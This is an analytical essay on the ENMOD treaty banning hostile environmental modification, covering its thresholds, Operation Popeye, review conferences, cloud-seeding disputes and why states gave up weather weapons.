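Article II defines the techniques broadly enough to include changes to living things, the Earth's crust, its waters, the atmosphere and outer space. Martin explained that the words "deliberate manipulation of natural processes" exclude incidental damage, such as bomb craters and the exhaust of military vehicles. An artillery barrage that accidentally sets off even a severe landslide does not break the convention. In April 1976, in answer to a British question, he also confirmed that using herbicides to upset the ecological balance of a region would be a violation.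 His answer extended the ban beyond storms and earthquakes to a practice the United States had used over large parts of Vietnam.

The treaty does not define the three adjectives in the threshold clause. Their agreed meanings are in the understandings, which the disarmament conference sent to the General Assembly with the draft:

- "Widespread" means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
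- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets.

Martin first suggested that "severe" should mean "very serious" disruption and damage, so the agreed wording sets a lower threshold than the American starting point. The legal standing of the understandings is less clear than their content. UNODA calls them an integral part of the convention but also notes that they belong to the negotiating record, not to the treaty text. A government could dispute how far they bind it, though it would struggle to offer a better account of what the negotiators meant.

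These are low thresholds. An area of 400 square kilometres is a square 20 kilometres on each side. In the Idaho experiments of 2017, twenty minutes of cloud seeding left traces of snow over more than 2,300 square kilometres, equivalent to an average of 0.05 millimetres of water. That effect would be widespread by the agreed definition, but harmless. Article I also requires that the effect cause destruction, damage or injury.

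Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in June 1977, only weeks after ENMOD opened for signature, uses similar words. It prohibits methods of warfare that are intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The International Committee of the Red Cross fact sheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* describes the two treaties as complementary. The protocol prohibits such damage whatever weapon causes it, while ENMOD prohibits using the environment itself as a weapon.

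| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions to meet | Any one of the three | All three together |
| Duration | Months, or about a season | A decade or more, as its negotiators understood it |
| Role of intention | The manipulation must be deliberate | Covers damage that is intended or expected |
| Who or what must suffer | Another party to the convention | The natural environment |

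The protocol's threshold is extremely high because damage must meet all three criteria and last for decades. Judging by the drafting records, the devastation of the French battlefields in the First World War would probably not have reached it. Flooding a valley for one growing season could violate ENMOD while falling well short of the protocol's threshold.

ENMOD protects only its parties. Some delegations wanted it to cover every state, but most thought governments would then have no reason to join. A party would not violate Article I by using weather modification against a non-member or against rebels on its own territory, unless the damage spread to another party.

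The understandings also list examples of forbidden results: earthquakes, tsunamis, an upset in a region's ecological balance, and changes in weather patterns, climate patterns, ocean currents, the ozone layer and the ionosphere. Martin explained that the negotiators had chosen cases that would always be violations. If a state produced any of these effects by hostile use of an environmental modification technique, everyone could assume that the results would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The entry on weather patterns mentions clouds and precipitation, so on a literal reading hostile rainmaking is always illegal, which the Pentagon had not set out to accept. But the text also supports a narrower reading, in which wetting one stretch of road does not change a weather "pattern".

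### What it leaves alone

ENMOD does not ban research, development, testing or possession. It allows a state to design a technique for hostile use, build the equipment and train crews to use it.

This was deliberate. The American negotiating scenario described research on environmental modification as inherently dual-use and a ban on military research as impracticable to verify. At the August 1974 meeting, Ingersoll said it was impossible to tell whether such research was for peaceful or military purposes. Both points are reasonable for cloud seeding. But the agencies had already agreed among themselves that they wanted no limits on research, and the difficulty of verification supported that position.

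Article I of ENMOD mentions only use, so Vöneky is wrong to write that both ENMOD and the Biological Weapons Convention prohibit the development and use of weapons. The biological convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, and leaves their use mainly to an older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925. A government that broke the biological convention would have something to hide in peacetime, such as a laboratory or a stockpile, whereas a government can break ENMOD only by attacking someone.

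Article III protects peaceful use. According to Weather Modification History's *ENMOD Fact Sheet* (2016), the convention does not "hinder the use of environmental modification techniques for peaceful purposes". Parties also undertake to exchange scientific information about such use. The convention does not settle whether a particular peaceful project is lawful, so if one country seeds clouds for its farmers and a neighbour complains of lost rain, the neighbour must rely on other rules.

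The convention provides for no inspectors, no declarations of equipment or programmes, and no routine monitoring. Each party must prevent violations in territory under its control. A party that suspects another of a violation can consult that government or ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts. The committee can make findings of fact and give expert opinions, but its rules do not allow votes on matters of substance, so experts who disagree would report their different views.

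A party can also complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Other parties must cooperate with the investigation, and if the Council decides that a violation has put a party in danger, they must help that party if it asks. The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote the first draft and had the most resources for breaking the treaty, each held a veto and could stop the Council from acting against them.

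Guhin acknowledged in his paper that nobody had made an extensive study of how to verify limits on use. He judged that scattered seeding flights were unlikely to be detected, but that repeated or large-scale operations were more likely to be. This gave the threshold clause a practical justification, because the ban would at least concentrate on operations that other governments might notice. Detecting the flights would not be enough to prove a violation, however, because the convention requires proof of their effects.

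### Whether it would have outlawed Operation Popeye

No treaty specifically against environmental warfare existed when the Air Force seeded clouds to make rain over Southeast Asia. If ENMOD had been in force from 1967, with all the countries concerned as parties, the seeding would easily have met parts of its legal test, because it had a military purpose and deliberately manipulated a natural process in the atmosphere.

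The treaty's threshold is harder to apply to the operation. In 1976 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said only that the convention would have prohibited the operation if its effects had been widespread, long-lasting or severe. This restates the test without applying it, and the answer depends on what counts as the effect.

If lawyers judged each seeding separately, the operation would probably have been legal. Each seeding's effect normally lasted half an hour and never more than about six hours. A few seeded clouds might cover less than several hundred square kilometres, and two extra inches of rain added to twenty-one would be hard to call severe.

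The operation looks quite different when judged as a single campaign. Crews seeded whole river basins from March to November each year to keep the ground saturated for longer. If they succeeded even modestly, the effect covered far more than several hundred square kilometres and lasted for much of a season, and either would have been enough for the ban to apply. American officials had recognised the distinction between single flights and campaigns. The version of the ban that Ford approved was meant to cover "continuous and extended precipitation modification", for instance to cause extensive flooding or drought, while permitting localised tactical rainmaking. Yet the same officials assumed that it would not cover what they had done in Southeast Asia. That assumption is difficult to defend, because the operation ran to 2,602 sorties over six rainy seasons.

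Treating the flights as one campaign makes more sense, because the planners did so. The operation was meant to work through accumulated rain, and nobody expected a single cartridge to close the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

Even then, a complaint might well have failed for lack of evidence. North Vietnam would have had to show that seeding had increased the rain and that the extra rain had caused damage. The Defense Department could not verify the results even though it knew where and when every crew had flown, and North Vietnam would have had none of the flight records. A violation is harder to prove when the technique is weak, so the clause gives the most protection to marginal rainmaking of the kind the United States had practised.

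Most of the damaged roads were in Laos, whose government had agreed to attacks on the trail in general, but the trucks and supplies belonged to North Vietnam. Article I covers injury to another party and does not require it to occur on that party's territory, so North Vietnam could have complained about its losses. It would have had to complain to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

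### Weiss's warning and the reply

Edith Brown Weiss, an international lawyer then at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the 1974 joint statement's promise to overcome the "dangers" of military environmental modification implied that armed forces could also use it "in an acceptable way" (quoted by the Carnegie Council). She later warned that the threshold might limit the ban to what neither side planned to use.

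Documents that were secret at the time support her view of American intentions. Guhin had warned the White House that critics would say the same thing, and Ellsworth and Ingersoll had more or less said it themselves. The Pentagon's option would have prohibited mostly things that nobody could do. When Miller explained that it would ban long-term applications, Kissinger called this "double-talk" and asked what it would actually prohibit.

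The treaty's defenders had two replies. One was Pell's argument that a ban is most useful before a weapon exists. According to the official American account, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, hostile environmental modification played no major part in military planning, but someone might develop it later, and it would then threaten serious damage. The argument is sound, though it would have been stronger if the treaty had also banned developing the techniques.

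The other reply was that the exemption was tiny. The Dutch delegate, van der Zee, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that he had looked for hostile acts the convention would still permit and had found little beyond making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border. The Soviet delegate, Likhachev, described the ban as covering artificial changes in clouds and precipitation, and mentioned no exception for tactical rainmaking. Several governments, including Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, supported the text on the understanding that later review conferences could correct its faults.

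Van der Zee was closer to the treaty's wording, while Weiss was closer to the aims of the government that had supplied most of it. The United States accepted "or" in place of "and", along with a low threshold for each adjective, and so agreed to a broader prohibition than its defence officials had wanted. It kept some room for small-scale rainmaking only by leaving the limits uncertain, and any large campaign would have risked crossing them.

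Kissinger did not expect the limits to matter much. He told the August 1974 meeting that the choice between a partial and a complete ban would make no practical difference until there was a war. In a major war, he said, the United States would have to reassess its position, and he thought the Soviet Union would too.

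## What states have done since 1978

No government has admitted attacking an enemy with weather or geophysical weapons since ENMOD entered into force in October 1978, and there is no public evidence that any has done so. The Red Cross lawyers Murphy and Obregón Gieseken write in *ENMOD*, their March 2026 defence of the treaty, that no party has ever made a formal complaint under it.

This record is convincing for steered hurricanes and deliberate earthquakes, because nobody knew how to produce them. It is weaker for rainmaking. Operation Popeye ran for four years before a newspaper mentioned it, and people living under the seeded clouds could not have told the extra rain from an ordinary monsoon. A closed state could have done the same on a small scale without anyone noticing. In the mid-1990s Coble found little evidence that any other country was working on military weather modification.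 This finding carries some weight because he was arguing that the US Air Force should take it up again, and a foreign programme would have helped his case.

### Two review conferences and no third

The parties first met to review ENMOD in Geneva in September 1984, when about 35 of the 45 attended. Their final declaration, which the UN Office at Geneva released as *Review Conference of the Convention Prohibiting Hostile Use of Environmental Modification Techniques*, confirmed that all parties had kept their obligations, noted with satisfaction that nobody had needed the complaints procedure, and concluded that six years in force had demonstrated the convention's effectiveness. That conclusion overstated the evidence, because nobody had inspected anything and six years without a complaint were likely whether or not the treaty was restraining anyone. Delegates disagreed about whether to widen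 the ban and left it unchanged.

ENMOD's first serious test came in 1991, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells and oil poured into the Persian Gulf. The worst damage covered about 800 square kilometres, easily enough to count as "widespread" under the agreed understandings. Argentina called it a clear-cut example of what the convention prohibits. But Iraq had signed the convention without ratifying it, so the ban did not bind it.

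Lawyers still disagreed about whether the fires would have violated ENMOD if Iraq had been a party. *How Much is Too Much?* (Paul 1992) describes a workshop that the Canadian government held to prepare for the second review conference. Experts there argued that it was hard to prove Iraq had meant to damage the environment, since it might simply have wanted to impede or impoverish the victors. ENMOD does not cover incidental damage, so it would not cover the smoke if Iraq only wanted to destroy Kuwait's wealth. Coble, however, treats the fires as a kind of smokescreen. Using smoke to impede the victors would have strengthened the case against Iraq, because troops who burn oil to darken the sky are changing the atmosphere on purpose.

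Paul also reports a general understanding that "long-lasting" meant about a decade, which is the standard for Additional Protocol I. If his account is accurate, people advising a government on ENMOD were applying a much higher threshold than the season or so its negotiators had agreed on.

Thirty-two of the 55 parties attended the second conference, in September 1992. With Kuwait in mind, they discussed whether the convention covered simple methods of destruction as well as future technology. They agreed that it covered one simple method, the hostile use of herbicides, if that use upsets the ecological balance of a region and so causes effects above the threshold. In doing so, they adopted the answer that the American negotiator, Joseph Martin, had given in 1976. They could not agree on whether it covered fire, floods or poisoned water. Canada's delegate, Peggy Mason, pointed out that it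 was odd to read ENMOD as a ban on herbicides and technologies not yet invented.

Canada had hoped to lower the threshold and create a way to investigate suspected violations, but the threshold clause remained, according to UNODA. In a draft General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 1992), sponsors welcomed the conference's finding that the parties had again faithfully met their obligations.

By March 2026 the parties had not held a third conference, more than thirty years after the second. Ten parties can require the UN Secretary-General to call one, but when he asked in 2013, fewer than ten said yes. Raczek (2022), a former climate adviser to the Secretary-General, urged governments in *Geoengineering* to respond when the question came up again in 2023. If governments feared an attack of this kind, at least ten would probably have asked for a conference.

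### What remained of American military interest

The US military continued to research weather modification after its rainmaking flights had ended and been exposed. According to Coble, Defense Department funding for this research peaked at $2.8 million in 1977, the year the United States signed ENMOD, and ended in 1979. Civilian work also shrank. By his figures, combined state and federal spending on the field fell from $19 million in the 1977 budget year to $5 million in 1992.

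When Coble was writing, the Air Force's only remaining weather modification system was at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington state. Its 23 sites around the base sprayed liquid propane into cold fog, freezing the droplets so that they fell as ice. Two similar systems, in Alaska and Germany, had closed. Fairchild's system saved the Air Force $4.5 million during the 1980s by letting aircraft take off and land in fog, but by the mid-1990s it was losing money. Crews had used it only three times in two years, partly because commanders worried that ice on nearby public roads might lead to lawsuits. A roughly $20 million proposal to clear warm fog with lasers went no further than a study because nobody in the armed forces had stated a need for it.

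Coble described interest in the field as "nearly nonexistent" and thought the military was being too cautious. A 1995 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction had repeated ENMOD's agreed thresholds, which leave room for small operations, but he wrote that in practice the armed forces read the treaty as barring any involvement in weather modification. In 1974, by contrast, the Pentagon had fought to keep tactical rainmaking. Coble wanted the services to consider "benign" techniques, such as clearing fog over a target or making fog to hide troops. As a first step, he proposed that the Joint Chiefs rewrite their instruction to define which of these techniques were legal.

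His work was a student thesis at the School of Advanced Airpower Studies, written in 1995–96 and published in 1997, with a disclaimer that it did not represent official views. A much better-known paper, *Weather as a Force Multiplier* (House, Near and colleagues, 1996), came from the same base in August 1996 and argued that American forces could "own the weather" by 2025. The two papers were not independent signs of renewed interest, since the second paper's lead author, Colonel Tamzy House, also provided the technical review of Coble's thesis.

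House and colleagues wrote their paper for Air Force 2025, a study of future capabilities that the service's chief of staff had ordered. In their opening scenario, the United States fights a South American drug cartel that owns hundreds of fighter aircraft. Uncrewed aircraft seed clouds to build up thunderstorms over the places the cartel must defend, because the cartel's pilots avoid storms that American aircraft can fly through. Other aircraft spread a layer of high cloud to hide the attack from satellites. House and colleagues also proposed causing drought, flooding supply routes and disturbing the ionosphere to disrupt communications.

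The House and colleagues paper carries a similar disclaimer and warns that its scenarios are fictional. It also states that American forces were not using any of the proposed techniques and had no plans to. House and colleagues omitted almost all discussion of severe storms and large-scale climate modification because they saw no way to overcome the technical obstacles within thirty years. They wrote that they would otherwise have listed these as military options, despite the conflict with UN agreements. So these seven officers had no objection in principle to exploring weapons that the treaty prohibits, but their paper is poor evidence that anyone was building them.

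No known programme followed either document. The Army had a programme called "Owning the Weather for the Battlefield", but according to Coble it only supplied commanders with weather information. House and colleagues had expected better forecasting to lead to weather control by 2025. Forecasting improved a great deal, but by the end of 2025 there was no public sign of the system they had described.

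### Civilian seeding and accusations of cloud theft

Civilian cloud seeding has continued to grow. By 2022 more than 50 countries had weather modification programmes, according to the World Meteorological Organization figure that Raczek cites. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were expanding theirs, and Mexico's air force had recently begun seeding clouds. China planned to be able to modify the weather over half its territory by 2025. A plan on that scale means many more aircraft, rockets and trained crews, although it does not make seeding any more effective.

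In 2018 China also launched Sky River, a project to relieve water shortages and improve its food supply. China has seeded clouds on the Tibetan plateau, where several of Asia's major rivers rise. Fortune (2025) quotes the researcher Marine de Guglielmo Weber warning that downstream countries such as India could see this as affecting their water. Seeding may have little effect on the rivers, but a government that already distrusts China could still blame the seeding for a dry year.

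In July 2018, during a severe drought, Brigadier General Gholam Reza Jalali, the head of Iran's civil defence organisation, accused Israel of tampering with Iran's weather. Israel Hayom's *Drought-stricken Iran accuses Israel of stealing clouds, snow* (2018) quotes him as saying that joint teams from Israel and a neighbouring country were making the clouds that entered Iran "barren". He added that Iran also faced "cloud theft and snow theft". He said an Iranian scientific study had confirmed his claim, but the head of Iran's weather service contradicted him, according to Ynet's *Iranian general says Israel stealing Iran's clouds* (2018). Jalali later retreated from the accusation.

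Suspicion persisted after the official retreat. Levinsohn, in *Iranian expert accuses US, Israel of cloud theft*, reports that an Iranian water expert, Mohsen Arbabian, later accused Israel and the United States of diverting rain clouds over decades. In April 2026, while Iran was at war and striking targets in the United Arab Emirates, social media users claimed that it had destroyed an Emirati rainmaking centre and that rain had then returned to Iran. SEE Check's *Climate War* found no credible report of such a strike. It traced the story, through a Turkish news site, to a since-deleted post from an account connected with the Iranian embassy in Afghanistan. ARIJ's *Clouds of Conspiracy* calls the centre fictitious and reports that users then shared genuine flood footage as proof. DW's *Fact check* (2026) also judged the claims misleading.

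Scientists can reject with some confidence the accusation that cloud seeding caused a drought across a country as large as Iran. Even the higher estimates put the gain in precipitation from seeding suitable clouds at no more than about 20 per cent. Scientists would find it much harder to disprove a claim that seeding upwind had slightly reduced one province's rain in one season, because natural variation hides such small changes. Flight records could show whether anyone had seeded the clouds, but a government that suspects its neighbour of lying has little reason to trust the neighbour's records. ENMOD's procedures would not have helped, because Iran signed the convention but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined.

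People blame seeding for too much rain as well. After floods in Dubai in 2024, the Emirates denied having seeded clouds before the storm. Northeastern University's *People are blaming cloud seeding for the Dubai flooding* notes that Californians had blamed seeding for storms that February, before the state's pilot programme had begun. The French writer Mathieu Simonet, who campaigns for UN protection of clouds, told Fortune that the real risk of cloud theft was "psychological".

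### A broader reading of the treaty

For most of its history, ENMOD had a poor reputation among lawyers. They usually read it as a ban on artificial hurricanes and earthquakes, which nobody could make. Some of this reputation rested on scholars citing one another. In 1982 the arms control expert Jozef Goldblat wrote a critical commentary. Richard Falk relied solely on that commentary in 1989, Mark Caggiano cited Falk in 1993, and Andy Rich cited Caggiano in 2004.

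In a 2024 article in the American Journal of International Law, Joanna Jarose of the University of Adelaide challenged the usual reading of the treaty. Its negotiators listed earthquakes, tsunamis and storms as examples and said the list was not exhaustive, but lawyers had treated it as a definition of what the treaty covers. The treaty's actual definition does not require advanced technology. The parties agree that it covers the use of herbicides, which is as simple as crop spraying. Jarose concludes that deliberately burning forests, triggering avalanches or poisoning water can also break the treaty if the effects are large enough. She gives a shorter version of her argument in the Lieber Institute's *ENMOD* (2025).

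Her reading is the better fit because nobody has found words in the definition that cover herbicides and leave out fire. The case against her is still reasonable. The preamble refers to "new means of warfare", and the superpowers removed burning vegetation and changing rivers from the text when they replaced the Soviet draft. In 1992 the parties considered extending the herbicide ruling to other simple methods and could not agree. Her reading will have little effect on what armies do unless governments adopt it.

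The destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in June 2023 shows what would change if states adopted the broad reading of ENMOD. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the convention, and the flood covered at least several hundred square kilometres. If Russian forces blew up the dam to flood the land below, which Russia denies, they probably violated the convention on the broad reading. Ukraine has made no formal complaint under the convention, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. On the narrow reading, states have complied with ENMOD because it forbids little that they can do. The broad reading makes the treaty more useful, but it also means that states may have broken it without anyone invoking it.

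Some governments have shown new interest in ENMOD. At a Red Cross conference in October 2024, Nigeria and the member states of the European Union pledged only to consider joining, and some of the EU states, including Germany, were already parties. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken count 78 parties, only nine of which joined in the past twenty years. China was one of the nine, so France is now the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the convention. Uruguay and Senegal have made violations a crime under their own law, and Australia's 2024 guide for reviewing new weapons includes an ENMOD check.

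Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, who accept Jarose's broad reading, give four reasons for joining now:

- Technology has advanced.
- Climate change may tempt armed forces to manipulate the environment.
- Ecosystems are already fragile and may recover more slowly.
- Investigators have better tools for documenting damage.

They overstate the first point when they write that science has "caught up with the seventies-era imagination", because scientists still cannot steer a hurricane or choose the date of an earthquake. The fourth point is stronger. Satellites and field researchers can now show how far damage extends and how long it lasts, which are two of the three tests in the threshold clause. That evidence could make up most of a case about a burned forest or a breached dam, but in a case about cloud seeding, investigators would still have to prove that the seeding had caused the damage.

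### Solar geoengineering

The lawyers' claim about technology is most plausible for solar geoengineering, which is reflecting some sunlight into space to cool the Earth. One method would spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Others would brighten clouds or ice. Australian universities have tested sea-salt sprays over the Great Barrier Reef, and according to Raczek a non-governmental group planned to scatter tiny glass beads on Arctic ice.

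Governments have not agreed on how to regulate geoengineering. A proposed resolution failed at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, and the assembly was still divided on the subject in December 2025. Some legal scholars therefore see ENMOD as a possible forum. Its definition of an environmental modification technique is broad enough to include solar geoengineering, but it bans only military or other hostile use. A country that cooled itself and disrupted its neighbour's monsoon could say it had acted peacefully. Raczek wants the parties to agree on what "peaceful" and "hostile" mean, though a better definition would not establish what a government had intended.

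A serious drawback of stratospheric particles as a weapon is that winds would spread them around much of the globe within months, changing the climate of the attacker and its allies too. A dispute is more likely to arise over a government that uses them for its own benefit and accepts the harm to others. ENMOD leaves such disputes to other rules, and governments have not yet written any specifically for solar geoengineering.

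### What "abandoned" means here

No state is known to have had a hurricane or earthquake weapon, so governments gave up the idea and some of the research. The United States did give up an operational technique, rainmaking, when it stopped the flights in 1972 and ended military research in 1979. Unlike a state giving up biological weapons, it did not have to destroy a stockpile or close a factory. Silver iodide stayed on sale, and cloud seeding for farmers and water companies stayed legal.

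The means of hostile rainmaking are therefore more widespread now than during the Vietnam War. Operation Popeye used five aircraft and cheap cartridges, and many governments now own or can hire the equivalent. Mexico's air force already flies cloud-seeding missions. A government that wanted to repeat the campaign could probably start within a season, and ENMOD would not forbid it to prepare, but it would lack evidence that the rain would make a military difference.

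States have therefore abandoned cloud seeding as a weapon, but they could take it up again quickly. During the 2026 war in the Gulf, Iran, which was short of water, attacked the neighbouring United Arab Emirates, which had an active seeding programme. Claims of a "climate war" spread widely, but no credible evidence emerged that the Emirates had used seeding against Iran.

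## Which cause did most of the work

Militaries abandoned weather and geophysical weapons through several decisions, which may have had different causes. They never built weapons that steered hurricanes or set off earthquakes. The United States stopped making rain over Southeast Asia in July 1972, and as far as anyone knows, no state has used rainmaking as a weapon since.

Poor performance, exposure and the treaty could each explain these outcomes. A fourth, more cynical explanation is superpower convenience, meaning that Washington and Moscow wanted an agreement to sign and picked weapons that neither would miss. All four may be partly true. One way to weigh them is to ask what else should have happened if each had been the main cause.

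### What each explanation predicts

Poor performance is a stronger explanation when it includes the few settings where seeding could be useful, as well as the physics. In the 1974 U.S. Senate hearing, Lieutenant Colonel Soyster called an operation like Popeye "almost unique to this area of the world". Seeding could add much rain only where heavy rain already fell, and rain could block only primitive roads. Few other enemies would depend on dirt tracks in a monsoon. Armed forces were also learning to fight in bad weather, and the Department of Defense study of that year listed radar bombing, infrared sensors and better landing systems among the ways to do so. If poor performance was the main cause, commanders should have lost interest as the results came in, whether or not newspapers found out, and other states should have reached the same decision independently.

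The argument for exposure rests on the date of the last flight, two days after Hersh's article, and on what was happening in Congress. The CIA's *Developments During Your Absence* (1972), a memorandum to the agency's director, reports serious concern within the administration about a Senate amendment to end the war. Perhaps a dozen senators whose support the administration had assumed were undecided. A member of the Armed Services Committee's staff thought the rainmaking story might come up in that debate. The White House could therefore have lost votes on the war itself, which mattered far more than rainmaking. If exposure was the main cause, the flights should have stopped soon after a credible disclosure, even though commanders still wanted them. Publicity should also have ended other weapons that were more useful.

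Supporters of the ENMOD treaty can argue that it lasts longer than the other causes, since scandals fade and techniques may improve, but the treaty has no end date. If it was the main cause, we would expect military work to have continued until governments signed it and then shrunk. We would also expect planners to have cited it when they turned down proposals, and states outside it to have behaved differently from its members.

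If superpower convenience was the main cause, the treaty should forbid what neither side wanted, allow what one of them did want, and include weak checks. ENMOD fits this well, since the Pentagon's preferred version exempted the one technique of this kind that American forces had used, and each superpower could veto action against itself. But convenience explains only why the treaty exists and why it is weak, not why the flights stopped two years before the Moscow summit. This explanation also depends on the weapons' poor performance, because giving them up was convenient only while they could do very little.

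### The order of events

The last seeding flight of the Vietnam-era weather programmes came more than four years before the UN General Assembly adopted ENMOD, so the treaty cannot have ended the flights. When they stopped, Senator Pell was calling for a treaty, but neither superpower had proposed one. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas of technologies that states delayed or gave up, therefore gives the law too much credit when it lists these programmes among those that treaties ended.

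American policy had not ended the flights either, since it still left rainmaking open when they stopped. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Megan Lamberth, a former associate fellow there, have compared weather weapons with many other cases of arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), they write that the United States renounced hostile use of the environment in 1972. This overstates the pledge, which covered only climate modification. Guhin records that Nixon's directive of May 1972 put off any decision on military uses of weather modification.

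Poor performance doesn't explain the timing of the flights much better. The president's science advisers called the results inconclusive in 1966, before the full campaign began, and crews used more cartridges in 1971 than in any other year. If weak results had been enough to stop the campaign, it should have ended years earlier.

For hurricanes, earthquakes and tsunamis, the order of events suggests that poor performance was the main cause. In 1974, before any treaty talks, the Department of Defense reported that it had no programmes for modifying the oceans or the Earth's crust and that nobody could do either in a controlled, militarily useful way. It called the state of the art "minimal" even for fog and rain. There was also no secret hurricane weapon that press exposure or a treaty could have stopped.

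Military research is the only area where the timing is consistent with the treaty having caused the decline. By Coble's figures, Defense Department funding peaked in the year the United States signed ENMOD and ended two years later. Maas's claim is more defensible if he meant this research. But ENMOD does not restrict research, and spending on civilian weather modification, which the treaty explicitly protects, also fell steeply after 1977. Disappointment with the results could explain both declines.

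A simple rule shows how poor performance and exposure could have worked together. Suppose a government keeps using a technique as long as

V > m + p × C

where V is the military value it expects, m is the running cost, p is the chance that the public finds out, and C is the political damage if it does. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the rule helps to sort the evidence. Operation Popeye had a small V, but it also had a small m. For five years officials behaved as though p × C were small too. Hersh's article raised p to almost 1, in a month when the Senate was arguing about the war and C was unusually high. The bombing of North Vietnam was already public and did more political damage, but the administration thought its value was high enough to continue.

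Exposure is a better explanation than poor performance for when the flights ended, but it was enough only because the administration had so little to lose by stopping. Without Hersh's reporting, the flights would probably have ended in 1973 anyway, when American bombing of Laos stopped. But his article alone would probably not have ended them if seeding had reliably closed the Ho Chi Minh Trail for an extra month each year.

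### What the treaty may still have done

The flights had ended before ENMOD, so the treaty did not stop them, but it may have discouraged governments from starting them again. The best evidence is Coble's report that by the mid-1990s the US armed forces read the treaty as barring any involvement in weather modification, although its text does not rule out small operations. Under that reading, an officer who proposed making fog or rain even on a small scale would have had to persuade a lawyer before persuading a commander, which may be enough to deter proposals for a technique of marginal value.

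A ban on using a technology can also slow its development. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws this lesson from nuclear power. Costs normally fall as manufacturers build more of something, so when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new reactors, engineers learned more slowly how to build them cheaply. Similarly, a ban on hostile rainmaking might have denied armed forces the practice they needed to improve it.

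But civilians have kept seeding clouds for decades, and the better evaluations still find small gains. Project Stormfury also had official support and no legal obstacle. If lack of practice had been holding these techniques back, civilian work should have produced something armies would want to copy. Cloud seeding remains weak despite being legal and well funded, which is some of the best evidence that the main obstacle was physical.

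If ENMOD had been the main thing holding states back, one of the governments outside it might have shown some interest in weather weapons. France has never joined, although it is a nuclear power with the scientists and money to explore them. China stayed out for decades, Israel has not joined, and Iran signed without ratifying. There is no public evidence that any of them built such weapons while outside the treaty, though a small secret programme could have escaped notice.

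ENMOD has also influenced later legal guidance. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken trace two provisions to it, one in the principles on protecting the environment in war by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, and one in the Red Cross's guidelines on the same subject. These texts keep military lawyers aware of the ban. They raise C in the rule above, the political cost of being caught, and this would matter most if a useful technique ever appeared.

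### Whether a ban on the impossible can succeed

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to control weapons from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They argue that success depends on how much states want a limit and how workable it is, and they break this down into several factors. Weather weapons do well on some of them and badly on others:

- Military value matters most, in their view. It was low for rainmaking and hypothetical for everything else.
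- Perceived horror covers needless suffering, indiscriminate harm and the risk of upsetting the political order or a tense crisis. A deliberate tsunami would rank very high, but two more inches of rain on a wet road would not.
- Clarity means that states know what they may and may not do. ENMOD does badly here, because the threshold clause leaves the limit for rainmaking open to dispute.
- States must be able to keep the rules in wartime. This was easy, since no army depended on the techniques.
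- Verification can rely on states' own observation as well as on inspectors. Other governments might notice a long seeding campaign but would probably miss scattered flights.
- Agreement is easier when few states are needed. In the 1970s the two superpowers mattered most, but many more governments can seed clouds now.

Scharre and Lamberth judge ENMOD successful, on the grounds that armed forces have neither developed nor fielded environmental weapons, some of which "would undoubtedly have military value". They count an agreement as successful if it restrains what states do. But no state will violate a ban on a weapon that nobody can build, whatever the ban's terms. To credit ENMOD with restraint, one would need a state that could have used a forbidden technique, saw some advantage in it, and held back because of the treaty. They do not identify one. Small-scale American rainmaking after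 1978 is the best candidate, though by then few officers wanted it.

Most of their general findings, however, suggest that ENMOD should have been fragile. They find that total bans tend to hold, while rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances tend to collapse in war, as limits on submarines and on bombing cities did. ENMOD forbids only effects above a threshold, so it looks more like the rules that failed. They also find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, and that armies at war hold back mainly because they fear an enemy will reply in kind. North Vietnam could not answer American cloud seeding by seeding clouds over the United States. The low value of the weapons explains ENMOD's record more easily than the design of the treaty does.

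### Weapons that separate the causes

Weather weapons were weak, exposed and eventually banned, so we cannot tell from their history alone which of these mattered most. Other weapons had different combinations of these conditions.

Herbicides were useful to the military, but their use was also exposed to the public. Between 1962 and 1971, American forces sprayed more than 70 million litres, mainly over South Vietnam, to strip leaves from forests that hid enemy troops and to destroy crops. Commanders valued defoliation because they could see the difference from the air. Scientists had been protesting for years when the public learned in 1969 that a chemical in Agent Orange, the most heavily used mixture, caused birth defects in laboratory animals. The Pentagon suspended Agent Orange in April 1970, and its large spraying aircraft flew their last mission in January 1971. In 1975 President Ford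 renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases.

Publicity therefore helped to end a technique that commanders wanted, before the United States had accepted any treaty against it. But publicity took years to work, and it needed evidence of harm to people, which the rainmaking story lacked. American troops were also leaving Vietnam by then, so giving up the technique was becoming less of a military loss. Scharre and Lamberth describe a similar case from the late 1970s, when public opposition stopped the United States from deploying neutron bombs in Europe. These weapons were meant to kill people while leaving buildings largely undamaged.

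Blinding lasers are better evidence for the power of a treaty. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. By then a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. Scharre and Lamberth report that no armed force has fielded blinding lasers, though many could. But armies gave up little, because the ban let them keep lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which achieve much the same result in battle. The laser ban probably restrained states more than ENMOD did, since they could easily have built blinding lasers.

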